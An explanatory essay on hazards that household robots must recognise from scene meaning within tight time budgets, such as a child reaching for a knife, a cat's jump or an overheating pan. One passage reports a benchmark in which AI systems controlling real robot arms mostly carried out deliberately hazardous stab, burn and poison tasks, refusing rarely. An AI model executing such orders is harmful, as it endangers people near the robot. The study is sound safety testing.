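# Robot hazards that emerge fast and can be recognised only by understanding the scene

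## What do a robot's fast and slow safety layers each see?

A robot is clearing a kitchen counter when a child of about three reaches for the knife beside the chopping board. The robot's geometric safety layer, the fast part of its safety system, acts on distances, speeds and forces, so it detects only that something has come close to the arm. To recognise a child and a blade, the robot needs a semantic judgement, which is a decision that a scene is dangerous because of what the things in it are and mean, and not only where they are. That judgement usually comes from a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images or video with text and answers in text, and it may come too late. A fast semantic hazard is a danger like this one, which the geometric safety layer cannot distinguish from a harmless scene and which leaves less time than the robot's semantic judgement needs.

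Roboticists make similar distinctions under other names. *Modular Safety Guardrails* (2026), a paper on robots that run on large pretrained models, separates action safety (whether the robot can physically do something within its limits) from decision safety (whether the act suits the situation). Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safety as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together stop most accidents. This analogy leaves out time. A layer that responds two seconds after the child has the knife gives no protection against that accident.

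### The geometric safety layer

The geometric layer uses a few measurements: the distance to the nearest object, the speeds of that object and the arm, and the force of the arm on whatever it touches. These come from laser scanners, depth cameras and sensors in the joints. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned controllers, says a fast loop like this runs about 100 times a second, while the slow loop, in which language models reason, runs about once a second. A hand moving at one metre per second therefore travels about a centimetre between checks of the fast loop and about a metre between checks of the slow one.

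Factories use the fast layer in two main forms. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps a minimum distance from people and slows down or stops if someone comes closer. This distance grows with the robot's speed, since a faster arm travels further before stopping. Power and force limiting allows contact, but the designer caps the arm's force and speed so that a touch does not injure. There are separate limits for a passing bump, where an elbow or hand can recoil, and for being clamped against a fixed surface. In the kitchen, a robot using separation monitoring would stop when the child arrived. A force-limited robot might carry on clearing plates, gently enough that a collision would not harm the child. Both systems would have worked as designed without stopping the child from reaching for the knife.

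From 2016, the industrial rules for these two methods were in a technical specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), numbered ISO/TS 15066. Most of them are now in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), numbered ISO 10218-2:2025, which includes a mandatory annex on the separation distance. The 2025 standard also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only a whole application, with its tool, workpieces and program, can be collaborative. The 2016 specification is still on sale, though ISO marked it for revision in June 2025.

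Neither document covers a kitchen. In the 2025 standard, ISO excludes household consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, and assumes in the introduction that the people near the robot are working adults. The 2016 specification applies only to industrial robots, though ISO notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. For the home, the published standard is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which includes mobile servant robots. Its intended replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft in the approval phase.

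Many newer designs add a safety filter between the controller and the motors. This software checks each motion command and, if a command would take the robot outside set limits, replaces it with the closest one that wouldn't. Suppose the controller commands the gripper to sweep left along the counter and a little forward, but the forward part would take it too close to a person. The filter keeps the leftward sweep and reduces or removes the forward motion. Safety filters often use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the robot is inside its limits and zero at the edge. The filter allows only commands that keep this value from dropping below zero.

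Filters can hinder a robot even when they work. Li and colleagues describe "over-refusal", in which a filter blocks valid movements because they pass near a limit. Repeated corrections can also push the robot into positions unlike any in its training, where it performs worse.

A filter can enforce a rule that depends on understanding the scene, provided that another component has already translated the rule into geometry. The survey's example is RoboGuard, in which a language model translates the instruction to stay away from a laptop into a formal rule that the distance between gripper and laptop must always exceed a set value. The fast loop then needs only the two positions and the set distance. But the translation happens in the slow loop, and a rule about laptops doesn't protect against a hazard such as a knife.

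### Why every object counts the same

The geometric layer's measurements do not distinguish one kind of intruding object from another, so it responds the same way to a toddler, a cat and a chair on castors if they are at the same distance and approaching at the same speed. This does little harm on a factory floor, where the main hazard is the moving arm itself and stopping it for a trolley loses only a few seconds of work.

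The fast layer is quick because it only has to compare a handful of numbers with thresholds, which takes very little computing. Having so few inputs also makes certification possible. An engineer can list the inputs, work out the right response to each, disconnect a sensor to check that the system detects the fault, and measure how far the arm travels before it stops. ISO sets performance requirements for these safety functions, with clauses on detecting faults in the safety system itself, and includes an annex of about 35 pages on ways to verify and validate the design.

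Learned models fit this procedure badly. Certification tends to assume deterministic, checkable behaviour, as Li and colleagues point out, but a learned controller is typically stochastic and opaque, and may behave differently when the lighting or the furniture changes. High average reliability is not enough either. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and acting as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes daily. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person in their operating area, which resembles separation monitoring, but it warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

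One response is to keep the two layers separate. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as protected zones around people. That argument is hard to dispute when a heavy arm is swinging near a face. Such layers help less with the knife, because the system has to identify the object as a knife before it can detect the hazard.

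### How a vision-language model reaches a judgement

A VLM's encoder divides each camera frame into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, in a form that training has aligned with words. A large language model processes these numbers together with a question, such as whether anyone in the picture is about to get hurt, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The answer draws on general knowledge from training on enormous amounts of text and images, such as the fact that small children grab things and that blades cut. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hot cup of coffee, which a robot should not hand to a child. This rule can't be expressed as a distance or speed, because the same cup moving along the same path would be fine for the child's grandmother.

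The delay builds up in stages. A single image of a small arm stretched over the counter could show a reach for the knife or for the bread next to it, so the system may need several frames to tell which. The frames then go through a network with perhaps billions of parameters, often on a remote server, which adds the time it takes to send data there and back. Finally, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A model that reasons in writing first may produce hundreds of tokens before it gets to the word "stop". The total delay varies a good deal with the model and the hardware.

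Designers can save time by using a smaller model or telling the model to answer without reasoning, but Jindal and colleagues found evidence that both hurt performance. They tested the main commercial models of September 2025 and found that the smaller, faster versions suited to running on the robot itself generally judged danger less well than the large ones. They call this a latency gap. In a separate task, where models had to point at objects while respecting a robot's physical limits, models of every size did better with more computation before answering. These models are now old, and a small model of late 2026 may well beat a large one from 2025. But designers still have to choose between speed and judgment as long as the larger or slower model of the day is the better judge.

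### The controller that moves the arm

In many recent robots, a different component controls the arm's ordinary movements: a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which is a learned controller that turns camera images and an instruction such as "clear the counter" into motion. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a current example from Google DeepMind in November.

A VLA policy is built much like a VLM. Both have an image encoder and a language model, but the last stage of a VLA outputs joint or gripper movements instead of text. Engineers usually start from a pretrained model and train it further on demonstrations, many of them recorded while a person steers the robot by remote control. Li and colleagues describe this training as mostly imitation. It raises the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action, given the images so far and the instruction. One widely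 used collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot.

Nothing in that objective refers to harm. The demonstrations teach safety only implicitly. The demonstrator did not knock over the glass, so the policy mostly doesn't either. There is probably no example of a situation like the child at the counter, since nobody would let a toddler grab a knife to collect training data. In that situation the policy does whatever its training makes most likely, which may be to keep clearing the counter.

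The robot may also be acting on an old image. Many VLA policies plan movements in chunks, each a sequence of future actions based on a single observation. This makes motion smoother and means the robot replans less often. If a child appears just after the observation, the robot will still carry out the rest of the chunk unless the geometric layer or another monitor interrupts it.

Two tests from late 2026 give reason to doubt that a controller built on a model with so much general knowledge will use it. In the RoboHarm benchmark, the group Robocurve gave three AI systems control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the 300 trials produced 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. These figures count refusals, not injuries, and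 obeying a hazardous order is a different failure from overlooking a child.

The other test is closer to the kitchen example. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved safely. In control of the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in real homes. But the contrast with the written versions shows that a model can give the right answer about toddlers and knives on paper and still fail to apply it when it has to work out from camera images who is standing where.

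The models in that study are general-purpose VLMs, not purpose-built VLA policies, but the distinction is becoming less clear. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite work in which a general model beat leading VLA policies at handling objects. If this continues, one model could both judge the scene and move the arm. That might let its understanding of the scene guide the motion more directly, but it would still have to process the frames and do any reasoning the judgement requires.

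### Speed against depth

Li and colleagues describe a safety-latency trade-off. A safety check takes time, and in a moving scene the collision it is meant to prevent may happen before the monitor finishes its diagnosis. They write that designers must "carefully balance reaction speed with reasoning depth". The usual compromise is the pair of loops described above. The slow loop interprets the scene and sets the limits, and the fast loop, which they call "semantically blind", enforces them. The limits can therefore be a second or more out of date. Li and colleagues consider VLM monitors that run about once a second poorly suited to fast collisions, even when the monitors can order a halt.

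One attempt to escape the trade-off is a monitor called RC-NF, which learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the objects in its task normally move. It raises a signal in under 100 milliseconds when the movement departs from that pattern. This is fast enough for many purposes, but the monitor detects only that a movement is unfamiliar, which may mean a child is taking the knife or somebody is sliding the chopping board out of the way. If the knife plays no part in the robot's task, the monitor might not be tracking it at all.

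The survey also suggests that driving can tolerate a delay of under 100 milliseconds, and household manipulation a longer one. That seems right for the robot's own movements, because kitchen robot arms move more slowly than cars. It is less clear for the child, because the child's reach takes the same time however slowly the robot moves.

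## Which hazards do both layers miss?

A fast semantic hazard meets two conditions, one about time and one about what the robot can measure.

A hazard meets the time condition if its time budget is shorter than the response time of the robot's semantic layer. The time budget runs from the first visible sign, when the scene first gives evidence that this particular harm is developing, to the point of no return, the last moment at which some action could still prevent the harm. The response time runs from the same first visible sign until the protective action is complete, so it includes sensing, computing, sending the command, and moving or stopping.

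A hazard meets the twin condition if there is a harmless scene, called its twin, with the same positions and speeds. For the child at the counter, the twin is the same child making the same reach, with a wooden spoon lying where the knife was. The geometric layer takes identical measurements in both scenes, so any rule that stops the robot for the knife also stops it for the spoon, whatever its thresholds.

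Twins are easy to find. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, give the example of a robot moving a cup of water above a laptop, where a spill would do damage even though nothing collides. An empty cup on the same path is the harmless twin. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built a benchmark from such pairs. Layout still matters. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) treats a cup of water as less risky when a shelf lies between it and the laptop. But a system can take the shelf into account only if it already has the information that water damages laptops.

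Taken literally, the twin condition is too easy to meet, because one can imagine a harmless twin for almost any danger. A twin matters in practice if it is common and reacting to it has a downside. Suppose a child reaches across the counter for bread, cups and spoons 200 times for every time she reaches for a knife. A geometric rule that catches the reach for the knife would also produce 200 false alarms (warnings or interventions when no harm was developing), and most families would switch it off.

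Engineers already consider both speed and recognition when they assess ordinary machines. According to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), the general standard, ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), has designers consider how quickly a situation can lead to harm (suddenly, quickly or slowly) and whether there is any awareness of the risk. Unlike a worker at a press, who can recognise some of the risk, a three-year-old in the kitchen depends on an adult or the robot to recognise it.

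### The same danger on a different robot

Both conditions depend on the robot, so the same event can be a fast semantic hazard for one robot and not for another. A ceiling camera may show the child's arm rising before the robot's wrist camera does, so the first visible sign comes earlier. A robot beside the knife can still pull it away when a robot across the room no longer can, so its point of no return comes later.

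The choice of model changes the response time. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured an average delay of 3.10 seconds for its own monitor, which pairs a small VLM with a large one, and 6.25 seconds for a single general-purpose model. If a danger leaves five seconds and the robot needs one second to stop, the monitor has four seconds to respond, so the danger is a fast semantic hazard only with the slower model. Models have improved since that test, and each improvement removes some dangers from the class, but a slow connection to a remote server can put them back.

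A twin has to match the dangerous scene in everything the fast layer measures, so some twins stop matching if sensors or small recognition programs give that layer more than distances and speeds. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, built such a safety filter for a wheeled robot in a simulated restaurant. The filter uses narrower image networks instead of a VLM to detect people, exposed blades, steam and flames, and combines these detections with laser measurements into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each object. With all other inputs fixed, 50 sharp objects scored 0.709 on average and 50 rounded or blunt ones scored 0.576. In the simulation, the robot also made a wider detour around a person carrying a steaming pot than a version that detected only the person did.

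That filter would still do little to protect the child. Zheng and colleagues multiply the severity of each risk by a measure of how close the object's path comes to the robot's route. This measure falls to 0.15 once the gap exceeds half a metre, so a knife in a child's hand a metre from the route adds little to the score, however sharp it is. The system identifies blades to keep the robot away from them. To protect the child, it would also need to represent the relation between the child and the blade, which is harder to detect than either one.

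### The child, the pan and the cat

A robot with an ordinary geometric layer and a VLM that takes several seconds would miss the hazard of a child reaching for a knife, because the geometric layer can't distinguish the knife from a spoon and the VLM responds too late. The fast layer could be given a rule about anything approaching the knife's stored position, much like RoboGuard's rule about the laptop. It could then distinguish the two cases until somebody moved the knife and the stored position became out of date.

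The pan fire is a much weaker example than it first appears. The geometric layer cannot distinguish a pan of overheating oil from a pan of simmering soup if their positions and speeds are the same, but a sensor can, without understanding the scene. *Machine Learning and Threshold Analysis of Sensor Data for Cooktop Fire Prevention* describes 60 experiments in a mock kitchen by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a partner. They recorded normal and unattended cooking with 16 sensors in the exhaust duct above the cooker, and in 39 of the experiments the contents ignited by themselves. The best single sensor measured volatile organic compounds, the vapours that come off hot oil and food. An earlier analysis, *Prevention of Cooktop Ignition Using Detection and Multi-Step Machine Learning Algorithms* (Mensch, Hamins and colleagues, 2020), reported an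 algorithm that identified pre-ignition conditions with an overall accuracy of 96.9% on the data available.

Oil left on a hot ring, the most common version of the pan fire, may not meet the time condition for this class either. In *Finding the Signal from the Smoke*, Ngai, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a video network on 30 full-scale kitchen fire experiments, and it predicted ignition up to 60 seconds ahead. That is a best case, but even half that warning would be enough for a VLM that takes several seconds to respond, provided it noticed the smoke.

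A vapour sensor can still give false alarms, because searing a steak also produces smoke and vapour. In *Sensors and Machine Learning Models to Prevent Cooktop Ignition and Ignore Normal Cooking*, Mensch, Hamins and colleagues (2021) aimed for a retrofit device that shuts off an unattended cooktop but leaves normal cooking alone. They wanted a retrofit because the US test for overheating covers only electric-coil cooktops made after June 2018. Some kitchen fires also give less than a minute's warning. A tea towel that slides onto a lit burner can catch fire quickly, and it gives off no oil vapour beforehand. A vapour sensor also can't detect whether a child is standing at the stove or the robot is about to pour water into the burning oil.

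Still, the pan shows a general way to take hazards out of this class, which is to directly measure a physical quantity that separates the danger from its twin. The clearest example is a table saw made by SawStop and described by CPSC, the US consumer-product regulator, which monitors an electrical signal at the blade. The human body conducts the signal much better than wood does, so the saw can distinguish a finger from a plank without having to understand the scene, and shut off the blade within milliseconds of contact. According to a later paper by CPSC staff, a mechanical brake stops the blade and drops it below the table.

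All the harm the saw's designers cared about happened at the blade, which they could wire. They could also wait for contact, since the first few milliseconds cause only a slight cut. A kitchen knife has no wiring, and the danger moves with whoever holds it. Dedicated sensors therefore suit fixed equipment such as hobs, ovens and taps, and they need not be on the robot. *Cooktop Sensing Based on a YOLO Object Detection Algorithm* describes a small object detector that monitors a hob and controls it over a Bluetooth link. A robot that receives a warning from such a device can act on it without a VLM.

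The cat example involves several hazards that need to be considered separately. Suppose the cat is sitting on a chair beside the counter. A distance sensor detects an object of a certain size at rest, and would give the same reading for a shopping bag or a cat that stays where it is. Before the jump, the only evidence may be a crouch and a fixed gaze, which a distance sensor doesn't interpret. Once the cat is in the air, the geometric layer has the information it needs to predict a collision with the arm, although it may have too little time left to use it. The cat's path alone is not enough to recognise the danger of it landing on a hot ring or knocking a knife to the floor, because the same leap onto a bare worktop is harmless.

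A partial remedy is to give the fast layer a label identifying the object as an animal. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs for Online Monocular Safe Control* (2026) classes a dog as a high-risk obstacle, and its filter acts earlier and keeps more clearance from it. But the risk categories are based on the physical scale of each kind of object. Dogs rank high because they are big, so a small cat that jumps might get less room.

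Cats also cause accidents that develop more slowly. Park reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the fire service in Seoul blamed cats for 107 house fires between January 2019 and November 2021, mostly because they had stepped on the touch-sensitive controls of electric hobs. The appliance takes time to overheat after the cat steps on it, which leaves time for a VLM to respond, or for a control lock that needs no judgement.

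Whether harm to the cat itself counts depends on the standard. ISO's general machinery standard excludes domestic animals, property and the environment. Its 2014 standard for personal care robots includes domestic animals among safety-related objects "where appropriate".

### Dangers that meet only one condition

Pu and colleagues mention metal in a microwave as a typical mistake for a household robot. A ceramic bowl of the same shape would be harmless, so a rule about positions and speeds can't catch the mistake. But this semantic hazard develops slowly, because the robot has to carry the object over, put it in, close the door and press start. A VLM with a delay of several seconds can step in at any of these stages, including after the start, when the robot can still press stop.

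In a similar test case from Pu and colleagues, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave, where it could burst. Their monitor ordered a halt at 5.78 seconds. Annotators had marked the point of no return at 3.9 seconds, but Pu and colleagues suggest that the accident was still preventable. They argue that hazards which take deep reasoning to recognise often develop slowly. If this were always true, there would be hardly any fast semantic hazards, and a small model could catch the quick dangers because they would all be obvious, like flames and collisions. The argument seems right for chemistry and heat, but it fails when a person or an animal supplies the motion, because a child can reach for a knife as fast as for a spoon.

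By contrast, a falling box is fast, but the robot can recognise the hazard from its motion alone and should keep clear whatever is inside. A falling cushion would move in a similar way and be harmless, but cushions seldom fall and avoiding one takes almost no effort, so this exception doesn't matter in practice.

The box poses a different problem while it is still on the shelf. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, simulated a four-legged robot walking towards hazards such as a loose ceiling fixture, a stack of blocks hit by a rolling ball, and toppling dominoes. A filter that used only the current geometry of obstacles kept the robot safe in 43.3% of 150 episodes. The same kind of filter with a VLM's predictions of what would move, and when, kept it safe in 99.3%. Telling a loose fixture from a firmly attached one takes judgement while it is still hanging. Once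 it drops, geometry is enough to identify the danger.

A good geometric layer could do better than the 43.3%. In these simulations, the filter added an object to its map only when the object's lowest point came within 55 centimetres of the floor, and then planned its braking as if the object were stationary. A layer that tracked falling objects from the moment of release would have had more time to react, though still less than the VLM, which could respond to the loose fixture before anything moved.

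The last case, a hand entering the path of an empty gripper, emerges fast, but the robot can handle it using distance alone. Whose hand it is and what it is reaching for don't matter, because the harm would come from the arm, and the arm can stop. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) notes that classical motion planning has often treated safety as the same as avoiding collisions. That is nearly correct for an empty gripper, but not when the gripper picks up a knife or when the danger has nothing to do with the gripper.

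### Carrying the danger, setting it up or standing by

When a child could reach a knife, a nearby robot might be holding the knife, might have left it within reach, or might just be in the room where a parent left it. The injury would be the same in each case, but different actions would help.

A robot that holds the knife controls most of the danger through its own movement, because it can slow down, stop or lift the blade away. It also picked the knife up seconds or minutes before the child arrived, so a slow model has time to label the object in the gripper as a blade. The fast layer can then keep a larger distance from anything that approaches. Only the child's approach has to be detected quickly, and the fast layer can do that by measuring distance. With this early labelling, many carried dangers no longer require fast scene understanding, so it is reasonable to expect a robot to handle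 them well.

If the robot put the knife near the edge of the counter and went to fetch plates, it may be too far away to act when the child reaches for the knife. The robot had a better opportunity earlier, when it chose where to put it. A knife within a toddler's reach is a precursor, meaning a standing condition that makes a hazard more likely and can be seen before the first visible sign. Putting down a knife is not urgent, so the robot could have waited for a slow judgement about where to leave it, and a faster model would add little. A robot that leaves blades within reach of toddlers has failed even if its emergency response is excellent. The remedy is a check at the end of each step of the task.

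A bystander robot has the fewest options. Stopping its arm doesn't help, because the arm isn't the hazard. It can call out, alert a parent, or try to move the knife or block the child, but only if it makes the semantic judgement in time. Physical intervention also puts a moving arm next to a child and a blade, so acting on a false alarm could injure the child. A spoken warning may be the most that the robot's designers can justify.

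American tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury, draws a comparable line. Under the current restatement, as Stapleton (2009) explains, courts presume a duty of care if someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, as the robot holding the knife does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm) § 39* separately covers duties arising from earlier conduct that created a risk, which is the position of the robot that left the knife out. Mere bystanders usually owe much less. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) traces the exceptions partly to earlier risky conduct and partly to relationships. The comparison is only a guide, because a robot owes no legal duties and any claim would be against its maker, owner or operator. But relationships matter for robots too. A family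 can reasonably expect more from a robot sold to mind children than from one sold to wash dishes, even when neither has touched the knife.

Research covers these roles unevenly. Pu and colleagues' 438 videos show dangerous actions by robots, so a good result on them is weak evidence of how well a robot would do when it only witnesses an accident. Kim and colleagues assume that the robot's choices don't affect how the dangerous object moves, and in their tests the robot is the one in danger. Roles can also change within seconds. A robot that puts down a knife to pick up a plate is no longer carrying a hazard but has left one behind, and a robot bystander that reaches in to help becomes a source of danger.

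### Where the boundary is vague

The two ends of the time budget are hard to locate, even for people watching a recording. Pu and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark when an action first heads towards danger and when it reaches the point of no return. Their marks differed by an average of 1.09 seconds for the first and 0.80 seconds for the second, which is about as long as the danger itself if it lasts only a second or two. Part of the difficulty is that Pu and colleagues define the point of no return as the threshold beyond which harm becomes highly probable. That may come well before the last moment at which someone could prevent the harm, as with the container in the microwave.

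A single figure for a hazard's time budget is therefore misleading. The same reach for a knife may take longer on one day than on another, and a VLM's delay also varies, so the VLM will recognise some instances in time and others too late. If the two ranges overlap, a designer should plan for the VLM to be late. Doing so makes the robot somewhat less convenient when the VLM is on time, but wrongly assuming that it will be on time can result in someone losing a finger.

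The line between a dangerous scene and a similar but harmless one can also be unclear. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari et al., 2026) separated hazards from things that are merely out of place, and found that VLMs often mistake unusual things for dangerous ones. Human annotators had trouble too, and the researchers dropped borderline images that the annotators still disagreed on after discussion. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it means the test contains fewer ambiguous scenes than a robot would meet in a real kitchen.

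A three-year-old holding a chef's knife is clearly a hazard, but two parents might disagree about a seven-year-old who picks up a table knife while helping with dinner. Zheng and colleagues address such doubt by giving every object a continuous score instead of a safe or unsafe label, so that the filter can keep more distance as the risk rises. This works for distance and would work for speed, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should shout.

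## How much time do these hazards leave?

A robot prevents a harm only if its response time fits inside the time budget:

wait for the next frame + computing + sending the command + stopping or moving < time from the first visible sign to the point of no return

The left side depends mostly on the robot, and the right side mostly on the child, the cat or the pan. If the robot responds by taking a knife away, it must get the blade out of reach before the hand arrives.

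Machine-safety engineers already use a version of this sum. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, defines overall system response time as the time from a sensor triggering until the machine has achieved the intended reduction in risk. That starting point works for a light curtain, which triggers as soon as a hand breaks the beam. But a camera may record a child's arm for a second or more before any model recognises the danger, so the response time for a semantic hazard has to be measured from the first visible sign.

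ISO also defines a safeguard's response time as a maximum, which typically includes an allowance for measurement error and friction. An average would be the wrong number to use, because if a designer plans for the 3.10-second average of Pu and colleagues' monitor, the monitor will respond late whenever its model is slower than usual.

### What goes into the response time

A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, but a VLM monitor usually samples frames less often. If it takes one frame a second, the wait for the next frame can be a full second and averages half a second.

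Queueing can add to the delay. Suppose a model takes three seconds per query and starts a new query only after finishing the last. If the child's arm starts to move just after a query begins, that query uses images from before the movement. The next query starts three seconds later and takes another three, so the alarm comes about six seconds after the arm starts to move. Overlapping queries would shorten the wait but require more computing hardware.

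The geometric layer takes milliseconds, while a VLM may need seconds. Sending the command over the robot's own wiring takes a few milliseconds, but a round trip to a remote server might take 0.05 to 0.2 seconds on a good connection and much longer on a bad one.

The time to stop an arm is its speed divided by its deceleration. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared stops in 0.1 seconds, after travelling another 2.5 centimetres. ISO notes that a machine can achieve the intended risk reduction while parts of it are still moving, so the robot need not come to rest. Taking a knife away is slower, because even a robot standing beside the counter could take a second or two to reach the knife, grasp it and lift it. A spoken warning takes about half a second to say, and then somebody has to act on it.

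Apart from the delay that Pu and colleagues measured, these figures are assumptions about a plausible household robot. They suggest three response times to test against each hazard. A geometric layer with a light, slow arm might respond in 0.1 seconds, and a small recognition program with a quick stop might respond in 0.5 seconds. The third time, 3 seconds, is for a VLM about as fast as Pu and colleagues' monitor, and is optimistic because it includes almost no time for waiting or braking.

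### The child's reach

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a safety equipment maker, gives the 2024 formula as S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z. S is the distance between the safeguard and the hazard, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the overall system response time. D<sub>DS</sub> is the distance a hand can travel past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z is a supplement. Engineers normally use the formula to find a distance, but it also gives the time available at a known distance. If the last two terms are zero, T is S divided by K.

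K, the assumed approach speed, is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for the upper limbs, although Pilz notes that 1.6 is also allowed for distances above half a metre. A hand half a metre from a knife would therefore reach it in 0.31 seconds at 1.6 metres per second and 0.25 seconds at 2.0.

These speeds come from practical experience with adults and teenagers at machines. ISO limits the standard to people aged 14 and over, and excludes running, jumping and falling. The standard also relies on the machine having a dangerous function that can stop before the person reaches it, and a knife lying on a counter has no such function.

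Measurements of children give longer times. In *Age-related changes in upper limb motion during typical development*, 17 children aged five to seven took an average of 0.86 to 1.03 seconds to complete a reach, depending on the task. Their hand speed peaked at about 1.1 to 1.2 metres per second in simple reaches. Teenagers aged 13 to 15 took about as long, though their hands moved faster.

Children can also be quicker than this. The control group in *Eye-hand coordination during visually-guided reaching in children with monocular deprivation amblyopia* took 0.50 seconds to reach out and touch a target, with a top speed of 1.32 metres per second. It is also unsafe to treat a child as a slower adult, because six- and ten-year-olds in *Kinematic characteristics of second‐order motor planning and performance* had a higher top speed than adults when reaching to grasp an object.

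The measured times are longer than 0.31 seconds mainly because a hand starts and finishes a reach at rest, while the calculation assumes it moves at 1.6 metres per second throughout. Erring towards the shorter time makes sense when guarding a press. For the child in the kitchen, 0.3 seconds is a cautious figure and 0.9 seconds a typical one, though the 0.9 figure is still an assumption for a three-year-old, who may reach more slowly or lunge.

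A monitor can't use all of that time. In the target-touching test, the hand took 0.19 seconds to reach its top speed and another 0.31 seconds to slow down and arrive. Early in the movement, the camera image shows an arm that has barely left the child's side and could be heading for the bread. If the monitor can identify the target only once the hand reaches top speed, more than a third of the reach time has already passed.

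The child's eyes might give an earlier sign, although children look at many things they never touch. In the same test, about a third of a second passed between the signal to reach and the start of the hand's movement. A system that could tell the child had noticed the knife might gain about that much time, or more, since a child who hasn't been told to reach may look at something for a while before reaching for it.

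Starting the count earlier, when the child still has two metres to walk before reaching for the knife, adds two seconds at an assumed walking speed of one metre per second and brings the time budget to 2.9 seconds. Whether the walk counts as the first visible sign is debatable. It is evidence that this harm is developing if the child is staring at the knife and heading straight for it, but still a precursor if she is only wandering towards the counter.

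All these time budgets end when the child's hand touches the blade. If she takes the knife by the handle, she may hold it for several seconds before anyone gets cut. That gives a slow model more time, but the robot then has to get the knife out of her hand.

### The cat's jump

Gravity gives a reasonable estimate of how long the cat takes to jump onto the worktop. If the worktop is 0.9 metres high and the cat clears it by 10 centimetres, the cat must leave the floor with an upward speed of about 4.4 metres per second. It then rises for 0.45 seconds and drops onto the worktop 0.14 seconds later, for a total of about 0.6 seconds.

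This calculation treats the cat as a point that starts at floor level. A real cat's body is already above the floor when its hind paws leave it, and its front paws land first, so the flight could be closer to 0.4 seconds. Starting from a chair does not shorten the flight much, because the cat takes off more slowly for a lower jump. From a seat 45 centimetres high, the same calculation gives about 0.5 seconds.

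Assuming the cat crouches for one second before jumping, the budget from the start of the crouch to the landing is 1.6 seconds. How much of this the robot can use depends on what it plans to do. It has until just before the cat lands to pull its arm back or move a knife away from the landing spot. A noise meant to deter the cat has a budget of only one second, because the cat can't stop the jump after take-off.

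A cat on the floor can be just as quick. At an assumed running speed of five metres per second, it crosses two metres of kitchen in 0.4 seconds. The walking speed in ISO's standard is therefore too low for estimating how soon a pet could arrive.

### The pan of oil

An oil fire on a hob takes far longer to develop. In *Exploring the thermal characteristics, ignitions and heat release of oils*, Hostikka, Jhatial and Aatamila (2023) heated thin layers of oil and butter in frying pans at full power. Fewer than half of these tests led to ignition, which occurred on average 309 seconds after the hob was switched on. Including tests with fish fingers in the pan, the average was 218 seconds on an induction hob and 372 seconds on a ceramic one.

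The time a robot has to act starts when the oil begins to give off a visible haze, because switching on a hob is not a sign of danger. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The Character of Residential Cooktop Fires*, heated 100 grams of corn oil in a small pan on an electric coil. The haze was too thin to measure until the bottom of the pan reached about 330°C. A white cloud then thickened above the oil until ignition at about 392°C.

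Their formula for that pan predicts ignition about 850 seconds after switching on, which means the temperature rises by a little over 0.4°C per second on average. At that rate, the last 62 degrees take about 140 seconds. This estimate is rough because the pan does not heat at a constant rate. The same calculation gives less than 40 seconds between haze and flames for a thin layer of oil that ignites after 218 seconds on an induction hob.

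Smoke alarms have given both longer and shorter warnings. In *Investigation of Residential Cooking Fire Suppression Technologies*, Hamins, Kim and colleagues (2018) burned cooking oil in a full-scale kitchen, and the alarms inside the kitchen sounded an average of 24 minutes before ignition. The warning was this long in large part because the oil heated slowly, taking more than an hour to ignite in many tests. They also cite an experiment in a small room where photoelectric alarms sounded about two minutes before ignition, close to the estimate for the small pan.

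In three of Hamins and colleagues' tests, the alarms sounded 26 to 75 seconds after ignition. All three tests used electric stoves with the extractor fan running, which diluted the vapour. A fan could also thin the haze visible to a camera, delaying the first visible sign.

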